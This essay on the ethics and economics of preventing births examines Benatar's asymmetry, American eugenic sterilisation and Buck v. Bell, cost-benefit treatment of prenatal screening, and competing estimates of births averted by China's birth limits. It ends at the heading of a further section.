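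Benatar argues that a person who exists has both happiness, which is good, and suffering, which is bad, while for someone who never exists, the absence of suffering is good and the absence of happiness is not bad. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however happy the life. Suppose the child in the earlier example would have $130,000 worth of happiness and $30,000 worth of suffering. Preventing the birth would then gain $30,000 for the suffering avoided and lose nothing for the happiness. Adding the $20,000 that the birth would cost other people, preventing it would be worth $50,000. Even if the birth cost other people nothing, preventing it would be worth $30,000.

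Benatar argues that the asymmetry explains beliefs most people hold. We think it is wrong to create a child who would live in agony, but we don't think couples have a duty to create happy children. We are sorry for people who suffer on a distant island, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

The most common reply to Benatar is that he judges pain and pleasure by different standards. He counts absent pain as good even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence, but counts absent pleasure as bad only if someone is deprived of it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman made an objection of this kind in a 2009 review. The beliefs he cites also have simpler explanations. Most people think that duties not to cause harm are stronger than duties to provide benefits, which would explain why there is a duty not to create a miserable child but none to create a happy one. Benatar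 replies that his asymmetry explains all these beliefs at once. That is an advantage, but a small one given how hard it is to accept his conclusion that every birth is a harm.

Benatar denied that people have a moral right to have children, but he defended a legal right and did not recommend force. Besides warning about hidden pregnancies, he objected to the intrusive policing that a ban would need. He considered a contraceptive that a state could add to the water supply, which would avoid most of the policing but still override people's autonomy. He also thought the law should allow reproduction while reasonable people disagree about whether it does harm. That disagreement could end, so his defence of the legal right is weaker than one based on a right over one's own body.

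An older theory, negative utilitarianism, gives priority to reducing suffering without relying on Benatar's asymmetry. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper proposed that governments should aim to reduce avoidable suffering instead of maximising happiness. R. N. Smart replied in the journal *Mind* in 1958 by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone who goes on living will suffer to some degree, so a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to use it.

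Popper's defenders can say that he was offering a guide for governments, not a complete moral theory. The philosopher Simon Knutsson has pointed out that the total view has a similar problem, since it would favour painlessly killing everyone if happier people could replace them. This is a good reply to anyone who uses Smart's case to defend the total view, but it doesn't make minimising suffering any more plausible. Others give suffering more weight than happiness but still count both, so the happiness in a life can outweigh the pain.

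Benatar argues that death harms people who already exist, and that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing. He therefore opposes killing and favours extinction through people choosing not to have children. But a rule against killing would not prohibit a ruler from secretly and painlessly sterilising everyone, which would also end human suffering within about a century. To condemn this, one has to say that the lost happiness matters, or that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to have children.

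## Is preventing the birth of "unfit" people the removal of a harm?

Several governments have tried to stop particular people from having children. American states did so in the name of eugenics, the project of improving a population's heredity by controlling who reproduces. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. The historian Stern (2021) counts 32 states with such laws, which sterilised about 60,000 people by the 1970s. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* puts the total at almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California. Most of those sterilised were inmates of state institutions whom doctors had labelled insane or "feebleminded".

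### A saving to the taxpayer

Supporters of these laws often pointed to public spending. A Texas bill printed in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* included a complaint that the insane had cost the state about a million dollars in 1910. The best-known advocates were the California businessman E. S. Gosney and the researcher Paul Popenoe. Gosney paid for Popenoe's surveys of California's institutions. They published a book in 1929, and Gosney's foundation then spread the case in pamphlets.

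One of these, the Human Betterment Foundation's *Human Sterilization*, estimated that 12 million Americans would suffer serious mental illness at some time and that 6 million more were "deficient in intellect". The foundation called these people, about one American in seven, "a charge and tax upon the rest of the population". It put the cost of their care at a billion dollars a year or more, and thought their crimes and accidents cost even more.

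The foundation then compared three policies: doing nothing, which it considered disastrous for later generations; locking people up until they were too old to have children, which it considered too expensive; and sterilising them and releasing them under supervision. The billion dollars was the cost of all mental illness and disability, not just the part that sterilisation would prevent, so the comparison only looks like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The states sterilised 60,000 people over some seventy years, a third of 1% of the foundation's 18 million.

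The savings on institutions were doubtful too. The British doctor Ormerod (1928), in *Some Points on the Care and Treatment of Mental Defectives*, cited an estimate that sterilisation alone would allow at most 3 to 5% of the people in institutions to leave. The others would still need supervision and training. Ormerod thought people were giving the economic argument too much weight.

The foundation also said that Californian families agreed so readily that the state hardly needed its power to compel. But according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Betterment Foundation (1928-1942)*, Popenoe himself had reported that up to a quarter of the women at one state hospital had accepted sterilisation as a condition of release. A family that has to choose between a daughter's sterilisation and years of confinement for her does not consent freely.

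### Buck v. Bell

The Supreme Court accepted the argument in 1927. A 1924 Virginia law let the heads of state institutions sterilise inmates with supposedly hereditary insanity or "imbecility". Officials at the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded chose an eighteen-year-old inmate, Carrie Buck, as the test case. Her mother was already in the Colony, and Carrie had recently had a daughter, Vivian, outside marriage. According to the University of Virginia's Claude Moore Health Sciences Library, officials would have their proof of inheritance if they could show that Vivian was likely to be an "imbecile" too.

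Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion for an 8–1 majority (FindLaw). He accepted the legislature's claim that Virginia was supporting many people who would be a menace if released but could support themselves if sterilized. He reasoned that a state that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

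Holmes's comparisons of sterilization to vaccination and military service are both weak. A vaccinated person gains some protection and can still have children, and the man in the vaccination case Holmes cited faced only a five-dollar fine. Soldiers die protecting their country, but Holmes saw Carrie Buck and any children she might have as a threat to it.

The Colony's superintendent, John Bell, sterilised Carrie on 19 October 1927 (*In the Letters of an 'Imbecile,' the Sham, and Shame, of Eugenics*, Undark, 2017). *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) later showed that little of the case was true. Carrie became pregnant because a nephew of her foster parents raped her, and the foster parents then had her committed. Her lawyer, a former director of the Colony, worked with the other side and called no witnesses. The evidence against Vivian was a social worker's impression that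 the baby, at about six months, did not look quite normal. Vivian later made her school's honour roll, and died of an illness at eight. The Colony also sterilised Carrie's younger sister Doris, telling her the operation was for appendicitis. Doris and her husband tried for years to have children, and learned the truth only in old age.

### Which mistakes depended on the science

The eugenic science was false. Doctors used "feeblemindedness" for many different things. *Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of Asian immigrants in California's sterilisation programme, describes it as a label for people who seemed unable to work productively or behave as others expected. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* reports the case of a teenage girl who told a religious leader in 1928 that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He didn't believe her, and the state hospital diagnosed her as a "moron"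 and sterilised her.

Even if feeblemindedness had been a single inherited condition, sterilisation would have reduced it slowly. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett assumed that it appears only in people who inherit two copies of a faulty gene, one from each parent. If 1 person in 100 has the condition, another 18 carry one copy and show no sign of it, and those carriers hold nine-tenths of all the copies. If a state sterilised every affected person in every generation, the share of people with the condition after n generations would be

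1 / (10 + n)²

If a condition is caused by a recessive gene and nobody who has it reproduces, it would take 22 generations for its frequency to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who supported eugenics, pointed out that the same formula gives a fall of 17.4% in the first generation, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 121. Aylward and McGuire (2025), in *Defective data*, describe how Britain's Eugenics Society built its 1930 campaign for voluntary sterilisation on that figure but stopped using it within months. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold had objected that only about one in twenty people certified as "defective" had a parent who was also certified, so sterilising certified people could reduce their number by 5% at most. Britain never passed a sterilisation law.

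A separate mistake was to count only what a person costs. Gosney and Popenoe's foundation left out what the unborn child might have produced, the parents' loss, and what the life would have been worth to the person living it. Virginia's own law contradicted this accounting by stating that people like Carrie Buck could support themselves once released. Buck did support herself, as a domestic servant, so there was little reason to count her future children only as a cost.

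An economist could correct those accounts and still treat the person as the harm. A flood wall protects people from a danger, but preventing these births treats somebody's child as the danger. Some conditions are so painful that a child who has one may have a life not worth living, and in those cases preventing the birth does prevent suffering. But the foundation mainly complained that these people were a burden on everyone else, and any child, elderly person or hospital patient can be a burden in that sense.

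The states also applied the measure only to people who could not resist it. Carrie Buck's lawyer objected that the law covered only inmates, and Karst (1986), in *Buck v. Bell 274 U.S. 200 (1927)*, reports that Holmes dismissed this as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments". The objection also matters to a cost-benefit argument, because officials can easily overlook a cost that falls on people with no vote, no money and no honest lawyer. The Court took unequal treatment more seriously in 1942, when it struck down an Oklahoma law that would have sterilised thieves but not embezzlers. It has never explicitly overturned *Buck v. Bell*.

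If the science had been right, only the first of these faults would have disappeared. Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, is inherited, and each child of an affected parent has a 1 in 2 chance of developing it. Very few people think a state should therefore sterilise everyone who carries the gene. The knowledge is useful to carriers, who can decide whether to have children, adopt or use genetic testing.

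Some victims of forced sterilisation lived to receive an apology. *California's Sterilization Survivors* estimates that up to 831 people sterilised by California's institutions were alive in 2016, at an average age of almost 88. In 2015 Virginia agreed to pay its survivors $25,000 each.

### What a prenatal test saves

Most health services now offer pregnant women tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome. The woman decides whether to take the test and what to do about the result, so testing is not coercive in the way Virginia's law was. But for decades economists evaluated the tests in a way that Gosney would have recognised. Hagard and Carter, writing in the *British Medical Journal* in 1976, compared the cost of testing older mothers in the west of Scotland with the cost of lifetime care for the children who would not be born. They found that testing mothers aged 40 and over would save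 more than it cost.

Suppose a health service spends $10 million testing 100,000 pregnant women for a condition that adds $300,000 to a child's lifetime care and schooling costs. If 100 women end their pregnancies after a diagnosis, the service counts $30 million in savings, a net gain of $20 million. If only 30 do, it counts $9 million in savings, a net loss of $1 million. When a woman uses the diagnosis to prepare for the baby and gives birth, the calculation counts her test as a cost with no benefit. A manager who relied on these figures would therefore want clinicians to pressure women like her to end their pregnancies.

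Some estimates also included lost earnings. In 1995 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the lifetime cost of each new case of Down's syndrome at $451,000, which included the value of work the person would not do. But someone who is never born does no work either, so preventing the birth recovers those earnings only if the parents go on to have another child who earns more.

Health agencies have largely moved away from this calculation, though some academic evaluations still count the cost of lifetime care. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the National Health Service (NHS), treats screening for Down's syndrome as a way to inform women's choices, and asks whether the test is accurate and the information useful to them. Chitty and colleagues took this approach in 2016 when they evaluated a newer blood test that examines fragments of DNA from the placenta.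 They estimated that using it as a second step would detect 195 more cases a year in the UK, avoid 3,368 invasive tests and prevent 17 miscarriages caused by those tests, at about the same cost to the NHS. They did not need to know how many women would end their pregnancies to make these estimates.

Leaving out the care costs is the better practice, because the screening service has promised not to influence women's decisions, and it can't honestly promise that while its budget depends on what they decide. An economist can object that the costs are real and that ignoring them is only politeness. Screening does reduce births, whatever its official purpose. When Denmark began offering it to all pregnant women in 2004, births of children with Down's syndrome dropped from about 60 a year to about 30.

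### The disability-rights objection

The American bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, made a well-known case against routine prenatal screening in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1999. She objected to ending a wanted pregnancy because of one fact about the child, as though that fact determined what the child's life would be like. She supported the right to abortion and did not want to ban the tests. She thought doctors exaggerated how bad disabled people's lives are and overlooked how much of the difficulty comes from inaccessible schools and jobs. She and others also argued that selective abortion sends disabled people the message that it would have been better if they had not been born.

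There is some evidence that doctors and parents underestimate how good these lives are. Skotko and colleagues surveyed 284 Americans with Down's syndrome aged 12 and over in 2011, and nearly 99% said they were happy with their lives. The true figure is probably lower, because the survey recruited through Down's syndrome organisations and included only people able to complete it. But it would have to be far lower to support preventing such births for the person's own sake.

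Philosophers who defend screening, such as Allen Buchanan, reply that making a reproductive decision isn't the same as sending a message. A woman who ends a pregnancy because she can't afford another child isn't insulting the children of the poor, and people who take folic acid to prevent spina bifida aren't insulting people who have it. The first comparison is a good one, but the second is weaker because folic acid gives a child a healthier spine, whereas selective abortion prevents the child's birth.

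Asch's objection seems to me much stronger against governments than against parents. A couple may have many reasons for their choice, most of them private. A ministry that publishes a table counting each prevented birth of a person with Down's syndrome as a saving makes a statement about people with the condition, even if it doesn't mean to. When Heidi Crowter, a British woman with Down's syndrome, challenged the law that allows abortion up to birth for serious disability, the Court of Appeal accepted in 2022 that the law could cause real hurt, but ruled that it did not violate her rights.

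### Choosing the child with the best prospects

In a 2001 article in the journal *Bioethics*, the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents who can choose among several possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. His argument does not depend on public budgets. His main example is a couple with two embryos from fertility treatment that are alike except that a test shows one to be prone to asthma. The couple has a reason to implant the other and, it seems, no reason to prefer the one prone to asthma. Savulescu thinks the same reasoning applies to traits that are not diseases, including intelligence.

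Choosing the embryo less prone to asthma benefits no child, since a different child would have been born otherwise (the non-identity problem). Rebecca Bennett therefore argues that parents who choose the embryo prone to asthma do nothing wrong, because they harm nobody. Savulescu can answer that one outcome may be worse than another without being worse for anyone, a claim most philosophers accept in other cases.

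Robert Sparrow's objection is harder to answer. Girls live longer than boys on average, so the principle seems to imply that every couple should have a girl, and that couples in a racist country should choose the child with the lighter skin. Savulescu and Guy Kahane reply that the principle gives parents one reason among several, which wider harms can outweigh. This reply defends the principle by making it much less demanding, and it does not settle how often disability itself is a disadvantage only because of how other people behave.

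Savulescu's argument does not support the decision in *Buck v. Bell*. His principle ranks the possible children of one couple, and every couple has a best possible child, so it can't show that some couples should have none. He also says that the state may try to persuade parents but should not force them.

### Who is targeted now

Officials and campaigners who want to limit births still tend to begin with poor women and prisoners. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* reports that doctors sterilised at least 144 women in California's prisons between 2005 and 2012 without proper consent, decades after the state repealed its eugenic law. One of the doctors called the $147,460 cost small "compared to what you save in welfare paying for these unwanted children".

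American politicians made the same calculation in the panic over "crack babies", the children of women who used cocaine while pregnant. According to Nursing Clio's *Climate Change, Crack, and the Dream of "Population Engineering"*, CBS told viewers in 1985 that the children's care would cost five billion dollars a year. Researchers later found that drug use in pregnancy was more widespread than people had thought, and that hospitals had tested poor women, especially poor black women, more often. Much of the drug's supposed cost may have come from poverty and a lack of prenatal care. Even after these findings, a charity founded in 1997 offered women who used drugs $300 for proof of sterilisation and advertised in poor neighbourhoods.

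*Fewer of Whom?* (Zacharias 2021), a legal study of the United States, argues that climate-based birth policies would repeat the pattern. Zacharias cites an estimate by the charity Oxfam that the richest tenth of the world's people cause about half of all emissions from personal consumption, and the poorest half about a tenth. The average person in the first group therefore emits about 25 times as much as the average person in the second. A government that limited births to cut emissions would have to start with the rich, but none of the American precedents she describes did. In the 1990s, legislators in thirteen states proposed paying women to use Norplant, a contraceptive implant that lasted five years. Some wanted to require it for mothers on welfare, and some judges made it a condition of probation.

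Zacharias is less convincing about present-day writers. She reads the philosopher Philip Cafaro as saying that people deserve reproductive rights only if they contribute enough to human flourishing. His sentence more naturally means that reproductive rights are justified by what they contribute to flourishing, a common consequentialist view that doesn't rank people. The 11,000 scientists whose declaration she criticises call for voluntary family planning and girls' schooling, and Hickey and colleagues would penalise rich parents and offer the poor only payments and services. So her evidence shows what officials have done with such arguments more than what these writers propose. That is still a good reason for caution, since officials would carry out the policy.

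She also thinks that voluntary contraception can violate poor women's autonomy if its purpose is to shrink the population. This goes too far as a general claim, because a woman who wants contraception and gets it is freer than before, whatever the donor's motive. But the motive can affect what the programme offers. Medicaid, the public insurance for poor Americans, paid for doctors to insert the contraceptive implant Norplant in almost every state, but some women who then wanted it removed struggled to find a doctor who would do it.

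## Did China's birth limits prevent as many births as claimed?

No government has used force to prevent births on a larger scale than China's. For years its officials defended the limits by saying they had prevented 400 million births. But estimates for the one-child rule alone range from 50 million to about 400 million, and some studies find no clear effect.

### From two children to one

In 1957 the economist Ma Yinchu, then president of Peking University, called for birth control in the *People's Daily*. Mao Zedong disagreed, and Ma had to resign in 1960 after a national campaign against his ideas. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) reports a total fertility rate of 7.5 in 1963 and about six in 1970. Deaths before the age of five had almost halved since 1950.

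The state reversed course in 1971, and in December 1973 it formally launched the "later, longer, fewer" campaign. It told couples to marry in their mid-twenties, wait at least three years between births and stop at two children, though some rural couples could have three. Provinces set up committees to enforce the targets, and birth-planning workers went into villages and workplaces. Some demographers call the campaign largely voluntary, but Guo and colleagues describe severe coercion. By 1978 the total fertility rate was below three. About three-quarters of the fall in China's fertility happened in the 1970s, before the one-child rule.

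The case for a stricter limit came from Song Jian, a missile scientist. At a conference in Chengdu in 1979, he and a colleague presented computer projections of China's population, and the prestige of defence scientists helped them prevail over more cautious social scientists. Song calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080. At that rate, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before, and a century spans nearly four generations.

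The weak point of Song's projection was its assumption that fertility would stay at three births per woman for a hundred years, when it had halved in the previous ten. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, add that Song took the 3.0 from a 1975 survey, and that better data later put the rate for that year at about 3.6. Song and a co-author wrote in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection, but over a century it would roughly double the final population.

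The Communist Party announced the one-child rule to its members in an open letter in September 1980. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) describes how officials at first enforced it through mass drives to fit women with intrauterine devices after a first birth, sterilise couples after a second and abort third pregnancies. Rural families resisted, and from 1984 the government let some rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. With such exemptions, the rules soon allowed an average of about 1.5 children per couple.

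Births rose in the late 1980s as the large generation born in the 1960s reached adulthood, and in 1991 the state tightened enforcement. Under the "one-vote veto" rule, local officials who missed their birth targets lost any chance of promotion. Fines for an extra child were typically two to seven years' income. Surveys in 1991 and 1992 put the total fertility rate at 1.65 and 1.52, but most scholars and officials assumed that parents were hiding children to escape the fines, and the government kept using a figure of about 1.8 until around 2010. Guo and colleagues conclude that this overestimate delayed the end of the limits by more than ten years.

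In 2013, the government began allowing couples to have two children if one parent was an only child, and in 2016 it extended this to all couples. In 2021, it raised the limit to three and abolished the fines, and it now pays parents to have children.

### How officials reached 400 million

The simplest way to estimate averted births is to extend an old trend. For each year,

averted births = (expected birth rate − actual birth rate) × population / 1,000

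where the birth rates are births per 1,000 people. Researchers working for the agency that enforced the limits drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and continued it. Hvistendahl (2017), in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, gives the result for 1998 as 28.4 births per 1,000 people, against 15.6 actual births. China had about 1.24 billion people, so the formula gives some 16 million averted births in that year alone. The total for 1970 to 1998 was 338 million, and in 2006 the agency's minister announced 400 million.

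A straight line fits those twenty years badly. The birth rate was 34.0 in 1957, 18.2 in 1961 during the famine and 43.4 in 1963. The method also assumes that almost nothing except the limits would have lowered births after 1970. In 16 other countries with birth rates close to China's in 1970, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, the average rate had fallen to about 22 by 1998. Using 22 instead of 28.4 cuts the estimate of births prevented in 1998 from 16 million to about 8 million.

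Officials later changed what the number covered. In 2006 the 400 million covered all the limits since 1970. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a vice-minister gave the same total for the period since 1980, crediting all of it to the one-child rule. Wang and colleagues think the agency was defending its own existence, because scholars were pressing the government to end the limits. That motive wouldn't make the number wrong, but the same total can't be right for both periods unless the 1970s campaign prevented no births.

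### Goodkind's comparison countries

Daniel Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau who published independently, thought the critics had dismissed the official figure without offering one of their own. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017), he projected China's population year by year from its 1970 level of 814 million. He kept China's death rates but replaced its birth rates with those of other countries whose fertility had once been at the same level.

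| Birth rates taken from | China's population in 2015 | People averted |
|---|---|---|
| China itself | 1,349 million | – |
| Vietnam | 1,711 million | 362 million |
| The 16 countries | 1,869 million | 520 million |
| India | 2,289 million | 940 million |

He considered the first two comparisons the most defensible, since Indians had much less schooling than the Chinese. Vietnam's culture and political system were similar to China's, but it also had a two-child limit, with much smaller fines. The Vietnamese figure therefore estimates the effect of China's harsher limits compared with milder ones.

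These are numbers of people, not births, and they include descendants. Suppose a limit prevents 100 births in 1975. About half would have been girls, and by 2005 those 50 women might have had 100 children. The population is then about 200 smaller, although the limit prevented only 100 births to living parents. In Goodkind's projection, by 2012 most of the averted births each year were to women who had never been born. This is why his estimate based on the 16 countries rises to 945 million by 2060, long after the limits ended. Even so, his estimates for 2005 are 257 million based on Vietnam and 381 million based on the 16 countries, so by his method the official 400 million was too high when the minister announced it.

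Researchers disagreed most sharply over how much to credit to the one-child rule. Goodkind estimated that the 1970s campaign accounted for about 120 million of the 520 million people, and attributed the other 400 million to the rule. Wang and colleagues reran his projection and found that it holds only if fertility would have jumped from 2.8 births per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980, which they called absurd. Goodkind told *Science* that he had assumed a jump to 4.0. For comparison, the American baby boom raised fertility by less than 0.5 births per woman between 1945 and 1946.

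The estimate depends largely on how far fertility is assumed to rebound. If it then follows the path of the 16 countries, Wang and colleagues get 305 million people averted by 2015 with a rebound to 4.0 births per woman, 239 million with 3.5 and 173 million with 3.0. With a rebound to 3.0 followed by Vietnam's path, they get 130 million. They offered these numbers only as a check on his arithmetic, because they think no simple projection is reliable.

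Goodkind defended the idea of a rebound in his reply, *If Science Had Come First* (2018), and summarised his reasons a year later. Couples who had postponed births in the 1970s wanted to have those children. The state was breaking up the collective farms, whose managers had monitored pregnancies, and parents who lost the farms' support would need children to look after them in old age. The government had also relaxed its rules on late marriage, and the average age at marriage fell by three years. He pointed out that fertility hardly fell in China in the 1980s while it was falling elsewhere in Asia, which would be odd if nothing was offsetting the strictest birth limits in history.

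That is a good argument for some rebound. But Wang and colleagues reply that the government relaxed the marriage rules because it thought the one-child rule had made them unnecessary, so without the one-child rule it would probably have kept the marriage rules strict. They also argue that the alternative to the one-child rule was the two-child campaign of the 1970s, which the state was very unlikely to abandon. Goodkind's figure of 400 million is closer to an estimate of what would have happened if China had dropped all its limits in 1980.

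He also argued from income. China reached a fertility rate of 1.5 when its income per head was about $2,900, while Taiwan reached it at about $27,000. Wang and colleagues answer that countries have reached 1.5 at incomes from $3,000 to $38,000, so there is no income threshold. For such a poor country, China had low child mortality and many girls in secondary school, both of which tend to reduce births. Fertility in Thailand, which had no coercive limits, followed almost the same path as in China after the mid-1980s. Vietnam was a poor match over that period because China's income per head was twice as high by 2000 and more than three times as high by 2015.

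The dispute was partly about whether anyone should estimate the number of averted births. Wang Feng, the lead critic, called the paper "morally irresponsible", and he and his co-author Cai asked the journal to withdraw it. They feared that governments would use a huge estimate to justify force. Goodkind was right to answer that demographers routinely estimate the effects of famines, since people who condemn a policy also need to know what it did.

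### Blending countries

Any choice of comparison countries is open to the charge that the researcher picked the ones that give the desired answer. Synthetic control is a statistical method meant to avoid this. A computer gives each country a weight, so that the weighted average of all of them resembles China as closely as possible before the policy began. The same weights then give an estimate of what would have happened without the policy:

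estimated fertility without the policy = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

Here F is each country's total fertility rate in a given year, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. If China's rate was 5 before a policy, an equally weighted average of a country at 6 and a country at 4 would match it. If those two countries later fall to 4 and 2, the average falls to 3. If China's rate is then 2.5, the policy's estimated effect is a reduction of half a birth per woman.

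Gietel-Basten and colleagues applied this method to both of China's policies. They found that the 1970s campaign had reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of the decade. The one-child rule had no statistically significant effect, and the blend implied that China would have had 70 million fewer people in 2015 without it. To test significance, they repeated the analysis on other countries as if those countries had adopted China's policies. After 1979, the gap between China and its blend was within the range they found for these countries. The method therefore could not detect an effect of the one-child rule, but this does not show that there was none.

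In *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* (2019), Goodkind objected that South Korea made up 75% of the blend for the one-child period. South Korea had one of the world's fastest-growing economies, and its fertility was falling exceptionally fast. The researchers' own averages support him, since they imply that income per head in the blend was about 2.7 times China's in the 1970s. He also objected that the researchers had dropped 123 countries for missing data, most of them poorer and with higher fertility. This objection is weaker because they had repeated the analysis with up to 123 countries and still found no significant effect.

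A better objection is that the blend was matched to China over years when the state was already forcing fertility down. It could match so steep a fall only by including South Korea. A blend fitted to the years before 1973 consists mainly of India, Jordan and Thailand. Goodkind estimates by eye that extending this blend to the present would imply that all the limits together had reduced the population by at least 700 million. The weights are objective once someone has chosen the starting date and the list of countries, but those choices can change the estimate by hundreds of millions.

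Qingfeng Wang, an economist who took no part in the dispute with Goodkind, used the same method and reached a different result. Wang (2025), in *Counting the cost*, estimates that the one-child rule prevented 50 million births between 1980 and 2015, or about 1.4 million a year. In an earlier version, *Missing Women, Gender Imbalance and Sex Ratio at Birth* (2019), he wrote that he had compared China only with countries that had no strict population controls or large wars between 1968 and 2015.

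Goodkind asked how a rule with no significant effect on births could have done all the harm its critics describe. This could happen if officials forced abortions on women who wanted a second child while couples elsewhere were marrying younger and having their first child sooner. The total number of births would barely change, but the women would suffer just as much.

### Comparing people and places inside China

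Another approach is to compare the Han majority, to whom the limits applied strictly, with ethnic minorities, most of whom could have two or more children. Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi (2025) did this using census data on nearly 4 million women, according to SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. During the 1980s the share of women with at least two children fell from 95.5% to 66.8%, or 28.7 percentage points. By 1990 the rule had made Han women 11 points less likely than similar minority women to have had a second child. Li and Shi therefore attribute 38% of the decline to the rule (11 divided by 28.7).

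The rule cut second births by 16.8 percentage points in cities, 7.5 in the countryside, and less than one among women who could not read. Urban families faced greater penalties, since parents with extra children could lose their jobs in state firms and the children could not attend subsidised schools.

The 38% could be too high because some women who had one child in 1990 later had another, so part of the effect was delay. Minority families, who were often poorer, might also have reduced their births more slowly than Han families even without a rule. But the 38% could also be too low. Another study that Guo and colleagues cite found that minorities copied the smaller families of their Han neighbours during the 1970s campaign. If they did so in the 1980s too, the comparison misses part of the rule's effect. The method doesn't explain the other 62%. Schooling and city life probably account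 for much of it, but habits that the 1970s campaign had already changed may too.

Researchers have studied the 1970s campaign similarly, by comparing provinces that set up their enforcement committees early with those that did so late. Chen and Huang (2020) attribute about half of the decade's fall in fertility to the campaign. In *The Limits and Consequences of Population Policy*, Babiarz, Ma and colleagues first put the effect at 0.88 births per woman, or 27% of China's modern fertility decline. Guo and colleagues report that the team's 2026 article puts it at 0.95 births, or about 30%. On either account, fertility would have fallen far by 1980 even without the campaign, though not as far as it did.

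Yicheng county, in Shanxi province, offers a more direct test of the one-child rule, because in the 1980s the government let it keep a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing between births. Qin and Wang, in *What have we learned from the 30-year two-child policy experiment in Yicheng*, estimate that in the long run this added at most two births a year per 1,000 people compared with similar one-child areas. If the same were true of the whole country, with about 1.2 billion people, the one-child rule would have prevented at most 2.4 million births a year, or 84 million in 35 years. Goodkind warns that Yicheng's officials were also highly coercive and that its birth rate had long been unusually low. One county can't settle the question, but 84 million is much closer to Wang's 50 million than to 400 million.

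The end of the limits also tested how many births they were still preventing. A team of demographers had forecast that if all couples could have two children from 2012, births would peak at almost 50 million a year. When the government allowed this in 2016, births rose from 16.5 million to about 18 million and then fell. Fang and Liu (2026), in *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline*, find that the change added only 0.023 births per eligible woman in the first two years. By then the limit was preventing few births, but that doesn't show how many it prevented in 1985, when far more couples wanted a second child. A generation of one-child families may also have led people to want fewer children.

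### Kerala and Tamil Nadu

Amartya Sen used a different comparison to argue that China did not need to use force. He compared it with two Indian states where many women could read and no law limited family size.

| Total fertility rate | 1979 | 1991 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Both states reduced fertility by more than China did, and Kerala ended up lower. But the comparison starts in 1979, after China's fertility had already halved under the 1970s campaign, and it is harder to cut fertility from 2.8 to 2.0 births per woman than from 3.5 to 2.2. China had also loosened its marriage rules, which held its rate up. Feeney and other demographers calculated that fertility between 1981 and 1986 would have been at least 15% lower under the old rules. People in the Indian states also faced some pressure, since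 India's clinics had targets for recruiting people for sterilisation until 1996.

Goodkind adds that Kerala was an outlier, with far more schooling than the rest of India, so comparing China with it makes China's programme look less effective than it was. India as a whole still had a fertility rate of about 3.6 in 1991. Using Kerala instead of all of India therefore lowers the estimate from Goodkind's 940 million to almost nothing. Sen's comparison shows that a poor society can reach low fertility quickly without legal limits, though it can't establish how many births China's limits prevented. Kerala is a more relevant example for China than India's average because China already had widespread schooling and low child mortality.

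### What the range does to a cost-benefit ratio

Suppose each averted birth saves other people $1,000, and the cost of enforcing the one-child rule, including the harm to those whom officials sterilised, fined or threatened, is $100 billion however many births it prevents. Then the ratio of benefits to costs is

(N × $1,000) / $100 billion

where N is the number of averted births. With Wang's 50 million the ratio is 0.5 and the policy fails. With Goodkind's 400 million it is 4 and the policy passes easily. An eightfold difference in the estimate becomes an eightfold difference in the ratio, although nothing has changed in what officials did to anyone.

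This leaves out the parents' losses, as Enke did. If they lose $700 for each child they wanted and didn't have, the cost becomes $100 billion + N × $700.

| Averted births | Ratio, ignoring parents | Ratio, parents lose $700 per birth | Ratio, parents lose $1,200 per birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 130 million | 1.3 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 400 million | 4.0 | 1.05 | 0.69 |

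Once the parents' loss is counted, the policy barely passes even with 400 million averted births. If parents lose more per averted birth than the $1,000 that other people save, the policy fails at any number, and each further averted birth adds to the net loss. Defenders who cite 400 million as the policy's achievement must therefore also accept a much larger loss to parents. They could reply that many of the 400 million would have been descendants of people who were themselves never born, so there were no parents to bear a loss. But the savings from averting those births come decades later, and discounting reduces them.

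The same problem affects claims about the climate. In 2014 The Economist ranked the one-child policy fourth among the actions that had done most to slow global warming, and credited it with avoiding 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If that figure is based on the official 400 million averted births, an estimate of 50 million would reduce it to about 160 million tonnes.

A defender of the one-child rule also has to show that it prevented births that a milder policy would not have. The government's target in 1980 was to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. In 1985 Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing would be enough to meet it. Under the one-child rule, China had about 1.25 billion people in 2000, which was above the target.

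## What did coercion cost the people subjected to it?

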